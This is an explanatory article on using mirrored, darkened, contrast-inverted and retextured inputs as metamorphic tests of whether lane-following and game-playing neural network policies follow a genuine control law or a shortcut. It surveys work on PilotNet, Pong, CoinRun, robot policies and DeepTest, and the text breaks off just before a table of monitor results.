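# Mirrored, night-time and retextured inputs as tests of whether a neural network policy follows a general control rule or a shortcut

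## Policies, control rules and shortcuts

A lane-following network is a neural network that takes an image from a forward-facing camera and returns a steering angle. Engineers train it on recordings of human driving, with each frame labelled with the driver's steering angle, and adjust the network until its angles are close to the driver's. They don't program a rule for staying in the lane, but the network may learn one, such as steering back towards the centre whenever the car drifts away from it. It may instead learn a shortcut that gives the right angle only on the recorded roads. One way to test which it has learned is to give it images unlike those in its training data (mirrored, darkened to night, inverted in contrast or covered in new textures) and compare its steering with what the rule predicts.

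A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. The standard example in driving is NVIDIA's PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image to pick out patterns, to turn raw pixels from one front camera into steering commands. The human driver's steering was the only training signal. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as five convolutional layers meant to extract features of the road, followed by three fully connected layers meant to act as the controller. But training adjusts all the layers together and no hard boundary separates the two jobs, so there is no fixed place in the network where an engineer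 could look up the car's position in the lane.

### A control law for keeping to the lane

A feature-based control law computes the action from a few task-relevant quantities read from the image. On a straight road two are enough: the lateral offset, which is the car's distance from the lane centre, and the heading error, which is the angle between the car's direction and the lane's. The law is

steering = −(k₁ × lateral offset) − (k₂ × heading error)

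All three quantities are positive to the left. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how hard the car corrects. For example, suppose k₁ = 0.1 rad per metre and k₂ = 0.5, and the car is 0.5 m left of the centre and pointing 0.04 rad (a little over 2 degrees) to the left. The offset contributes −0.05 rad and the heading error −0.02 rad, so the law gives −0.07 rad, about 4 degrees to the right, back towards the centre.

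Mirroring the scene changes the sign of both inputs, so the law's output changes from −0.07 to +0.07 rad. An output that changes in a matching, predictable way is called equivariant. Darkening the scene changes neither input, so the output stays at −0.07 rad and the law is invariant to darkening.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies a law of the same form to a Cessna taxiing down a runway, with gains of 0.74 and 0.44. A neural network estimates the offset and the heading error from a wing camera, and the handwritten law does the rest. The paper's model of the aircraft also explains why the law needs its heading term. For small angles, the offset grows at a rate v × heading error and the heading turns at a rate (v/L) × steering, where v is the speed and L the distance between front and back wheels. Substituting the law gives

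offset″ + (v k₂/L) offset′ + (v² k₁/L) offset = 0

where the primes stand for rates of change. This is the equation of a damped spring. The gain k₁ pulls the vehicle to the centre and k₂ supplies the damping; with k₂ at zero the vehicle would weave from side to side and never settle.

Control engineers use many variants. The Stanley controller, explained in *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), also combines the two errors, but it divides the offset term by the vehicle's speed and clips the result at the steering limits. In *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), a benchmark on a small car-like robot, the software passed the Stanley controller a speed of zero in every cycle. The divisor therefore stayed at its minimum of 0.1 m/s, and the effective gain at 8 per metre, however fast the robot drove. A tester comparing the robot's steering with the textbook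 formula would have found a mismatch unrelated to learning.

A neural network can implement a control law of this kind. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Oksanen (2026) had two large language models write the weights of a 253-weight network that steers a tractor along a path. The control laws that the language models stated matched the gains measured in the network. But the tractor's network receives the geometry of the path as numbers. A network trained on camera images comes without a stated control law, and its input contains much besides the lane.

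### Shortcuts that earn the same score

A shortcut is a cue or habit that gives the right action on the training data but has no stable link to the task. The simplest shortcut in lane keeping is a constant steering angle. Suppose all the recordings come from a circular track with a radius of 50 m, driven anticlockwise. A car with 2.7 m between its axles needs a steering angle of about 2.7/50 = 0.054 rad, or 3 degrees to the left, to follow the circle, and a careful driver's angles will cluster tightly around that value. A network that returned 0.054 rad for every image, even a black one, would do almost perfectly in an open-loop test, which scores the policy on recorded frames, so its actions do not affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, where the policy's actions do affect the images it receives next, the network might complete a few laps, but it would not correct the car's path after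 a bump pushed it off its line.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes training on camera views shifted to the left or right in the lane, each paired with a steering command that leads back to the centre. Adding transformed copies of training examples in this way is called augmentation. A network can then no longer do well by always giving the same steering command, because the correct command varies with the offset. Augmentation of this kind does much less to stop a network from steering by the scenery. If a hedge runs three metres from the lane centre along the whole training road, shifting the view moves the hedge and lane markings together, so distance from the hedge still reliably indicates distance from the centre.

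Bojarski and colleagues traced which regions of the image most influenced PilotNet's output. These included lane markings, parked cars on a street without markings, and grass at the edge of a road. When they shifted only the influential regions sideways, the steering changed in proportion, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. They take this as a sign of sensible driving, since people use the same cues. They may well be right, but a shortcut would produce the same result. Parked cars mark the edge of the road on some streets but block half a lane on others. Whether grass counts as a feature or a shortcut depends on how reliably it stays the same distance from the lane, which can't be judged from a single image.

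### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The video game Pong is simple enough for researchers to have found the misleading cue and removed it. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores a point when the other misses. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with points as the reward. Some agents were ordinary deep networks that worked from the screen image. Others worked from a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, and chose their moves with a decision tree that a person can read. The tree chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly used the ball, which one would expect a good policy to follow.

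The reason is that the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames and found a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

The deep networks showed no outward sign of the same habit. Researchers often inspect such networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Here the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that follows the ball and aims past its opponent. But an importance map doesn't show what the network computes from the parts it highlights. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and left the ball visible. The deep agents and the decision-tree agents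 both fell to the level of random play.

A network might fail on a screen with one paddle only because the picture is strange. Freezing the opponent's paddle removes much of this doubt. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stood still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Every object stays on the screen and looks the same. The change breaks only the link between the paddle's movement and the ball's, and if anything it makes the game easier. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and the table gives the average of the middle half of 30 games for agents from six training algorithms, all trained only on the original game.

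| Training algorithm | Original game | Opponent frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

When the opponent froze, five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, whose agents also had a different network design. They played the original game less well than most but lost little when the opponent froze, and the confidence intervals for their two scores overlap. So networks can learn the shortcut in this game, but not all of them do, and a result for one training method can't be assumed to hold for another. Blüml and colleagues also found IMPALA the most robust of the deep agents in their wider study, which included other Atari games and human players.

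A repair confirmed that the decision-tree agents relied on the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects the agents could use, the resulting agents played both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. For the deep networks, the evidence comes only from behaviour, though two different alterations support the same conclusion.

### How narrow and fragmented data produce shortcuts

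The correlation in Pong came from the opponent's program, but in robotics it often comes from how people collect data. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million robot episodes from many separately recorded sub-datasets. In one simulated scene, they told three of these policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in a different sub-dataset.

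Xing and colleagues divide whatever determines an observation into task-relevant factors u, such as the instruction and the position of the object, and task-irrelevant factors v, such as the camera viewpoint and the background. A shortcut becomes available when the two are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v). Separate recording makes this likely. Each sub-dataset covers few viewpoints and few tasks, and the sub-datasets overlap little. Take two of them with nothing in common, and let u and v vary independently inside each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a frame belongs to, and that one bit of information narrows down the task. Scaled by the total variety in u and v, the information they share comes to

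normalised mutual information = 4/(C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies (the variety, in bits) of u and v within the two sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the result is 1: the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result falls to one third. It reaches zero if both sub-datasets contain the same viewpoints and tasks in the same proportions.

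The team reproduced the effect on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π₀, a large pretrained robot policy, on demonstrations that paired viewpoint A with instruction C and viewpoint B with instruction D. When given instruction D under viewpoint A, the arm carried out instruction C. Its success rate on unfamiliar pairings was 20 per cent. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the rate to 75 per cent and eliminated the shortcut behaviour. Adding artificially generated views from the other camera position instead raised the rate to 55 per cent.

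More variety can also do harm. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task a different viewpoint, and a smaller policy's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The same should hold for driving: a network trained on a hundred roads, each recorded in one direction at one time of day, could learn a hundred small shortcuts. The experiments establish the mechanism under controlled conditions but do not identify which correlations the policies trained on the full pool exploit. Tests on altered inputs can help identify them.

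### Why ordinary test scores cannot separate rule from shortcut

Engineers usually test a finished network on data held back from training, but held-back frames from the same roads contain the same correlations. If the hedge stands three metres from the lane centre in every frame, a policy that measures from the hedge and a policy that measures from the lane markings return the same steering angles and get the same score, however many frames are tested. Only an input on which the two policies disagree can separate them, and the training roads supply none. Engineers therefore use out-of-distribution tests, which use inputs of a kind absent from the training data.

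Closed-loop tests have the same problem. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) reports 400 simulated runs of a taxiing controller under four cloud conditions, between 9 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, starting up to 5 m from the centreline and pointing up to 20 degrees away from it. After 20 seconds the offset averaged 0.29 m, and the heading error was below 2 degrees in every run. These results are good evidence that the controller corrects its errors on a clean runway in daylight, but they do not show how it handles skid marks, puddles or dusk. Testers also may not know which conditions are new to a network. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing gave its taxiing network, TaxiNet, to a team at Berkeley without describing the training images, so the team did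 not know in advance which conditions those images lacked.

Even a genuine control rule works only over some range of conditions. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that the language model GPT-6 Astra wrote for a miniature version of the game Breakout. Its rule is readable. Some units track the ball's direction, others predict the column where the ball will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Such a network scores about 500 on the standard game. It scored 0.5 with left and right swapped and 0 with the board upside down, so its rule fits only one layout of the board.

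The lane-keeping law also has limits. Without an added term for the bend, a car following it on the 50 m circle would settle about half a metre outside the lane centre, where the offset term supplies the missing 0.054 rad. Anyone who claims that a network follows the law therefore has to state the curvatures, speeds, lighting and road markings under which it should hold. Within that range, every alteration of the image implies a definite relation between the steering before and after. A tester can check this relation, called a metamorphic relation, without knowing the correct angle for either image.

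## Stating the rule, its rivals and the expected answers

Before running the test, the tester writes down the rule the network may have learned, lists the shortcuts that would have earned the same score on the training roads, and works out how each would steer on the altered image. The tester can then see whether the rule and a shortcut would steer the same way, in which case the test could not tell them apart. Making these predictions first also keeps the tester from fitting an explanation to whatever the network does.

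### The general formula

Let x be an image, T the alteration made to it and R the matching change in the action. The expected relation is then

policy(T(x)) = R(policy(x))

R leaves the action unchanged for an invariance and changes it for an equivariance. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula for computer programs in general and illustrates it with the sine function. A programmer can check a sine routine on any input, without looking up the correct values, by testing whether its outputs satisfy sin(−x) = −sin(x), which is an equivariance, and sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), which is an invariance.

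For a lane-following network and a mirrored image, T swaps left and right and R reverses the sign of the steering angle. If the network returns −0.06 rad for a frame, it should return +0.06 rad for the mirrored frame, whether or not −0.06 rad was the best angle. This matters because the human driver's steering angles were recorded only for the original frames, not for mirrored frames or frames with the road covered in a checkerboard pattern.

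A bad policy can also satisfy the relation. A network that returns zero for every image passes every invariance test, and it passes the mirror test because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. A network that has learned the lane-keeping law with both gains reversed also passes these tests, though it would steer the car off the road. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) note in *MarMot*, a system that monitors driving networks while they drive, that satisfying a metamorphic relation does not guarantee correct behaviour. The tester still needs the ordinary score on unaltered frames to rule out policies that are consistently wrong.

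Some expectations can't be written as equations. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) splits a metamorphic relation into an input relation, which states how the altered scene differs from the original, and an output relation, which states how the two outputs should compare. It uses three output relations: the output stays within a small threshold of the original, rises, or falls. "The car should be slower in fog" is an example of the third, because it requires a lower speed but doesn't specify how much lower.

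The input relation needs checking as much as the output. If darkening an image removes its lane markings altogether, the image no longer shows the same lane in less light, and the expected answer no longer applies. Mirroring can also change more than the tester intended. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024), which tests programs that predict where people will walk, gives the example of the word "Slow" painted on a street, which becomes unreadable when mirrored. The programs it tests receive a simplified map of the scene, with areas labelled by type, so mirroring does not cause this problem for them, but it can for a network that steers from raw images.

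### Origins in software testing

Software testers devised metamorphic testing for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. They call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Checking that no shorter route exists is difficult. But if the network has no one-way links, the program has a bug if its shortest route from B to A differs in length from its shortest route from A to B. It also has a bug if its route from A to B passes through C, but its shortest distances from A to C and from C to B don't add up to the total.

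The method starts with an output that looks right and a guess about what might still be wrong with the program. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 by repeatedly halving the list, and correctly returns position 6. But the program has a bug that makes it skip the first entry of the upper half whenever it moves there. Searching for either neighbour, 18 or 40, exposes the error. For several programs, Chen and colleagues drew up tables that matched each suspected error with a new input to reveal it and the result to expect. A tester can draw up the same kind of table for a neural network, listing suspected shortcuts instead of programming errors.

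### The first tests on steering networks

*DeepTest* took the method to driving. In it, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Their relation was an invariance: the steering angle should barely change when the light or weather changes, when the image is blurred, or when it is slightly shifted, rotated or stretched. Exact equality would have flagged many harmless differences, since a car can safely take slightly different angles on the same stretch of road. They therefore accepted any output that satisfied

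(human angle − network's angle on altered image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on original images

where λ sets how lenient the test is. The choice of λ matters enormously. For simple alterations such as blur and brightness, one series of counts fell from 23,391 violations at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, with the same networks and images throughout.

This formula compares the network with the human driver, so it works only on frames that have a recorded human angle. Tian and colleagues also applied a filter that would be a poor choice in a search for shortcuts. Because an image rotated by 30 degrees has no obvious correct angle, they counted violations from simple alterations only where the average error stayed close to its original level. This is reasonable for finding isolated faults in a network that usually steers well. But if a network steered by the brightness of the sky and failed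 on every darkened frame, its average error would jump and the filter would exclude the test that revealed the shortcut.

Tian and colleagues expected the steering to stay the same after a small shift of the image, which also conflicts with the lane-keeping law. Under that law, a sideways shift of the lane in the image means a new lateral offset, which requires a new steering angle. Bojarski and colleagues found that PilotNet's steering did change in proportion to such shifts. Tian and colleagues reviewed their 6,339 reported faults by eye and judged 130 to be false alarms. One of the two false alarms they print is an image shifted by 50 pixels in each direction.

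Zhang and colleagues objected that *DeepTest*'s weather looked artificial because its rain was a set of lines drawn over a dry scene. A network may fail on such a picture only because the picture is unrealistic. For *DeepRoad*, they trained an image generator on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, and used it to convert sunny recordings from Udacity. They then compared each network's steering angle on the sunny frame with its angle on the converted one, so they didn't need a human driver's angle. The table gives the number of frames on which the two angles differed by more than a set bound.

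| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so their ordinary scores did not predict this. In rain, every frame that differed by more than 10 degrees for Autumn also differed by more than 40, which suggests that the network broke down completely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause was its lack of memory of earlier frames. But Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent movement of parts of the picture between frames, and the generator converted each frame separately. Artificial rain that changed abruptly between frames could have ruined the flow even if the network had a sound rule for using it.

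### The expected answer is a choice

Both of these projects treated a change in steering as the fault, but under other relations the fault is a lack of change. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator with 11 relations taken from earlier work. Under five of them the car should slow down, for example when rain begins, a pedestrian appears at the roadside or day becomes night. A car that drove at night exactly as it had by day would violate the night-time relation.

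This needn't contradict the night-time invariance of the lane-keeping law, because the law concerns steering and the relation concerns speed. Yousefizadeh and colleagues (2024) use both kinds of relation, expecting steering to stay consistent when the weather changes and speed to drop when visibility does. But a tester has to say which output each relation covers, and the two outputs can interact. The Stanley controller divides its offset term by the speed, so a car that slows at night will steer more sharply for the same offset. In a closed-loop test, a tester who had predicted unchanged steering would record a failure even though the controller followed its formula exactly.

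The choice also depends on the purpose of the test. Ayerdi and colleagues use five relations for lane keeping. The steering should stay nearly the same when the image gets darker, higher in contrast, noisier or blurrier, and should reverse when the image is flipped. They tuned the first four alterations to levels the network could be expected to tolerate. Their system runs in the car and uses large violations to warn of trouble ahead, so alarms caused by unrealistic images would be useless. A test for shortcuts needs stronger alterations, because mild ones leave most of the correlations in the training data intact. For the flip, Ayerdi and colleagues also assume that the camera is mounted in the middle of the car, because flipping an image from an off-centre camera would make a centred car appear off-centre.

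*AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules into relations. Each relation names a type of road, a change to the scene and the expected response. For example, if a red light is added as the car approaches an intersection, the car should slow down. Other models then chose a suitable relation for each recorded scene and edited the video to match. On six driving networks and two sets of recordings, this method produced more violations in every case than nine relations written by people.

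Three experts in metamorphic testing mostly agreed that the relations matched the rules, with favourable ratings of more than 93 per cent in both regions. They objected to missing conditions. For example, a new 50 km/h sign is a reason to slow down only if the car is going faster than that, and a green light is no reason for a stationary car to keep its current speed. Liang and colleagues handle such cases by applying each relation only to scenes where it makes sense.

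They also asked 15 licensed drivers whether the networks' responses in 118 pairs of videos were reasonable. The drivers' judgements matched the results from the relations in 66.2 per cent of cases. Chance alone would produce agreement in about half, because the drivers' judgements and the relations each marked a little under half the cases as faulty. In one disputed case, a network kept its speed after snow appeared, which violated the relation, but the drivers thought the conditions safe enough. In another, a network slowed for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. The larger number of violations is therefore weak evidence of a larger number of faults.

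### Relations for robot arms

The same problem is harder for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick the apple", and returns a sequence of arm movements. Testers usually check only the final state, such as whether the apple has left the table. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) instead compared whole paths of the robot's hand, testing five models on two simulated robots and four tasks.

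In three of their relations the path should stay the same: the tester replaces the verb with a synonym, adds an object away from the target, or changes the brightness. In the other two it should change, because the tester negates the instruction or moves the target. If the target moves by a distance d, the relation is

α × d ≤ distance between the two paths ≤ β × d

The lower bound α catches a robot that barely responds, and the upper bound β catches one that overreacts. Together, the bounds define a loose form of equivariance, suited to an arm whose joints prevent its path from shifting by exactly as much as the target. The relation for negation is even looser, because it only requires "Don't pick the apple" to produce a sufficiently different path. A robot therefore passes if it stays still or if it sweeps the apple off the table by another route.

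Valle and colleagues applied all five relations to each of 1,864 runs that had passed the usual check of the final state, giving 9,320 pairs. The next table shows how many altered runs failed each kind of check at three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Violated the relation only | Failed the final-state check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
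| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The team set the tolerances at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the differences in a preliminary analysis. This choice largely determined the overall violation rates, which were 77, 48 and 25 per cent, near the expected 80, 50 and 20. Comparisons between relations at the same tolerance are more informative. At 0.3 m, adding an irrelevant object caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so clutter near the target is worth listing as a rival explanation for these models.

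### Rivals that have no visible cue

A tester can list rival rules by looking through the training images for anything that always accompanies the right action. In Pong, the tester would have found the opponent's paddle this way. The tester can still miss habits of action, because these need not depend on any object in the image.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Researchers trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still handled obstacles and enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only by accident. Moving right had always led to the coin during training, and the researchers suggest that the agent learned this habit because it is so simple. When they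 also randomized the coin's position in some of the training levels, the agent ran past it less often.

Moving the coin separates "go to the coin" from "go right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which is also on the right. The network's running estimate of its future reward rose sharply when that wall came into view, which gives this third explanation some support, although the agent does not choose its moves from that estimate. A mirrored level would separate heading for the wall from going right. An agent looking for the end wall should go left, while one that habitually goes right should push against the wall behind its starting point.

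In driving, the corresponding habit is a constant steering angle. A tester can find such habits by checking the recorded actions without the images. If the steering angles cluster around one value, or nearly all the bends go the same way, the list should include a habit.

### A table of predictions

Take again the circular track with a radius of 50 m, driven anticlockwise in daylight. The lane has a white line on each side, and beyond the lines a hedge runs along both sides at a fixed distance from the lane. On a frame with the car in the centre of the lane, the human driver steers +0.054 rad, and four candidate policies do the same:

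- **Lane-edge geometry** reads the car's offset and heading and the bend of the road from the outlines of the lane, whether the edges are light or dark.
- **Bright paint** finds the two brightest stripes on the road and steers by their position.
- **Constant turn** returns +0.054 rad for every image.
- **Roadside scenery** recognises the hedges by their outlines and steers by their position.

The predictions depend on what each alteration does. Here the mirror test flips the whole frame. The night version keeps the road visible in the headlights but leaves the hedges dark. Inverting the contrast turns the white lines dark and the road pale. The new textures cover every surface with patterns, some as bright as the painted lines, but keep all the outlines.

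| Candidate | Mirror | Night | Inverted contrast | New textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-edge geometry | −0.054 | +0.054 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Bright paint | −0.054 | +0.054 | unreliable | unreliable |
| Constant turn | +0.054 | +0.054 | +0.054 | +0.054 |
| Roadside scenery | −0.054 | unreliable | +0.054 | +0.054 |

"Unreliable" means that the candidate has lost its cue, so its output could be anything. It could give the right angle on a single frame by chance, so the tester needs many frames to recognise unreliable output.

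Only the mirror test distinguishes the lane-edge geometry rule from the constant turn, and only the night test distinguishes it from the scenery rule. Either test in the last two columns distinguishes it from the bright-paint rule. Singling out the geometric rule therefore takes at least three of the four tests. The constant turn does best on invariance tests because nothing in the image affects it, so a network that ignores its camera would get a perfect result on every test except the mirror test.

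Small changes to a candidate can change its row. If the hedge stood only on the right of the lane, a network that relied on detecting it there would fail to do so in the mirrored frame, so the mirror test would expose it too. If the hedges were close enough for the headlights to reach them, the night test would no longer expose the scenery candidate, and its row would match that of lane-edge geometry. "It uses the scenery" is too vague to test unless the tester specifies which scenery, on which side, and how the network recognises it.

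Real networks may also combine candidates. One that averaged lane-edge geometry with the constant turn would output zero for the mirrored frame, halfway between −0.054 and +0.054, so the tester should record the angles as well as whether they passed.

The four tests can't rule out some rivals. Suppose a low kerb runs half a metre outside each white line. Mirroring flips it along with the lane, the headlights light it at night, and its outline stays visible under both inverted contrast and new textures. A network that steers by the kerb will match the geometric rule in every column, because none of these alterations changes the distance between the kerb and the lane. To tell the two rules apart, the tester has to change that distance, either by shifting the kerb in the image or by driving on a road where it stands further out.

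## The mirror test

The mirror test compares a network's steering on a frame with its steering on the same frame flipped left to right. It is a good first test because it needs only one extra run of the network per frame and can detect a network that always outputs the same steering angle, which tests with darker, inverted and retextured frames all miss. Flipping the picture is easy, but it is harder to mirror everything else that should change with it and to judge how closely the flipped picture still resembles a real road.

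### Flip, run, reverse

Call the policy p, the frame x and the flip M. In an image w pixels wide, with columns numbered from 0, M moves the pixel in column j to column w − 1 − j. The tester runs the policy on the original frame to get p(x), runs it on the flipped frame to get p(Mx), and reverses the sign of the second angle. The flip, the run and the reversal together make a new policy,

q(x) = −p(Mx)

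The wrapped policy q mirrors each frame, runs the original network p on it, and reverses the sign of the angle p returns. If the network follows the lane-keeping law, p and q return the same angle for every frame.

Changing the sign works only if zero means straight ahead. If the network returns a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for straight ahead, the tester subtracts the output from 1 instead. If the network's output is one of several steering bins, the tester reverses the order of the bins.

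Any input besides the image must be mirrored too. Forward speed stays the same, sideways acceleration and the rate of turning change sign, and readings from paired left and right sensors are swapped. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles* (2026) applies both the sign changes and the swaps to the training data of a network that estimates a car's sideways speed. With four separate wheel speeds among the inputs, reversing the signs alone cut the error by 11 and 9 per cent on two cars absent from the training data. Swapping the wheel speeds as well gave a further 3 per cent reduction, which was within the spread of nine training runs. Testers should still swap them, because the outer wheels turn faster in a bend. If only the image is flipped, it shows a bend in one direction while the wheel speeds indicate a bend in the other.

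Mirroring a scene also swaps the car's left and right cameras. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) flips only the centre camera's frames when it adds mirrored training examples, because a flipped left-hand view looks like a right-hand view and would carry the wrong steering correction. If a network takes all three views at once, a tester can flip each view and swap the outer two.

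If a network keeps a memory of earlier frames, the test needs one memory for the real frames and another for the flipped ones. Ayerdi and colleagues recommend doing this by saving and restoring the network's internal state. With a single memory, the road would appear to jump from side to side at every frame.

### Driving with the wrapped policy

In a closed-loop test, the tester can either let the original policy drive in a mirrored copy of the simulated world or let the wrapped policy drive in the ordinary world. The two methods give the same result as long as the car itself behaves the same way to the left and to the right.

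Let s be the car's state, made up of its offset and heading, and let S reverse the sign of both. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the car steers by the angle a. The dynamics are symmetric if

f(Ss, −a) = S f(s, a)

In words, a mirrored car with mirrored steering ends up in the mirrored place. Now put the original policy in the mirrored world, in state Ss. Its camera shows the flipped version of the frame x that the ordinary world would show in state s, so the policy steers by p(Mx). The next state is

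f(Ss, p(Mx)) = S f(s, −p(Mx)) = S f(s, q(x))

The right-hand side is the mirror image of the state that the wrapped policy reaches in the ordinary world. The same argument holds at every later step, so the two drives are mirror images from start to finish. If one car leaves the road, the other leaves it at the same moment on the opposite side.

This argument still holds on a sloping road surface or in a side wind, because both are part of the world and are mirrored with it. It fails if the car pulls to the left, because the wrapped policy driving that car in the ordinary world corresponds to the original policy driving a right-pulling car in the mirrored one. An off-centre camera causes the same kind of mismatch.

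Closed-loop driving also makes small asymmetries visible. Suppose a network follows the lane-keeping law but always steers an extra 0.01 rad (about half a degree) to the left. This is easy to overlook on a single frame. But on a straight road with k₁ = 0.1 rad per metre, the car settles 0.1 m left of centre, where the offset term cancels the extra angle. Under the wrapped policy, it settles 0.1 m right of centre.

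### Leaving out the reversal

If the tester flips the frames but forgets to reverse the steering, even a policy that follows the control law perfectly drives the car off the road. In the earlier example, the car was left of the centre and needed to steer by −0.07 rad, to the right, but the control law gave +0.07 rad for the mirrored scene. Without the reversal, the real car steers by +0.07 rad and turns further left.

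The error then feeds on itself. With the wrong sign, the equation for the offset on a straight road becomes

offset″ − (v k₂/L) offset′ − (v² k₁/L) offset = 0

Both correcting terms have changed sign, so the spring now pushes the car outwards and the damping adds to its motion. At 10 m/s, with 2.7 m between the axles and the same gains as before, a car that starts parallel to the lane and 0.1 m from the centre is 0.6 m from the centre after 1 second and 1.5 m from it after 1.3 seconds.

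If a car swerves off the road as soon as the mirrored run begins, the tester should suspect the test software before the network. A quick check is to plot −p(Mx) against p(x) for a few hundred frames that include bends in both directions. If the network steers by the road, the two values should rise together. If one falls in a straight line as the other rises, the software has probably left out the sign reversal.

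### The part that reverses and the part that does not

A pass-or-fail verdict discards useful information. The tester can instead split the output for each frame into two parts:

reversing part = (p(x) − p(Mx))/2

non-reversing part = (p(x) + p(Mx))/2

The steering output p(x) is the sum of a reversing part, which changes sign when the frame is mirrored, and a non-reversing part, which stays the same. Suppose the network steers 6 degrees on a frame and −2 degrees on its mirror image. The reversing part is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 degrees and the non-reversing part is (6 − 2)/2 = 2 degrees. They add up to 6 degrees on the original frame and −4 + 2 = −2 degrees on the mirrored one.

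The 4 degrees are a response to something that changes sides when the picture is flipped, which could be the lane, the hedge or the kerb. The 2 degrees might be a habit of steering left or a response to something that flipping leaves unchanged, such as the picture's overall brightness. Comparing many frames can separate these two explanations, because a habit gives nearly the same non-reversing part in every frame, while a response to brightness varies with the brightness.

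Some non-reversing steering is harmless. A driver who sits on the left may keep the car 0.1 m to one side of the lane's centre, and a network that copies this driver faithfully will have a non-reversing part of k₁ × 0.1 m, or 0.01 rad. In some scenes, following the mirror relation is dangerous. If an obstacle stands in the exact middle of a symmetric road, the frame and its mirror image are identical, so the relation requires p(x) = −p(x). Only zero satisfies this, so a perfectly symmetric policy with a single fixed answer drives straight into the obstacle. A policy that always passes on the left violates the relation but avoids the crash. Ayerdi and colleagues exclude overtaking from their mirror relation for a similar reason, since drivers can usually overtake on one side only.

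The split can't detect a network that always returns zero, so the tester also has to report task success, measured either by how far the network drives without leaving the lane or by how much its ordinary steering angles differ from the human driver's.

Ayerdi and colleagues based their in-car monitor on the same quantity. Their score for a flipped frame is the size of −p(x) − p(Mx), which is twice the non-reversing part, or 4 degrees in the example. They tested it on a small wheeled robot that follows a coloured-tape track, and on a simulated car with a PilotNet-family network. The robot's monitor smoothed the score over ten frames and raised an alarm when it exceeded the highest value from seven normal laps by more than a tenth. The table gives the share of recordings with a false alarm and the share of departures from the track that the monitor flagged in advance.

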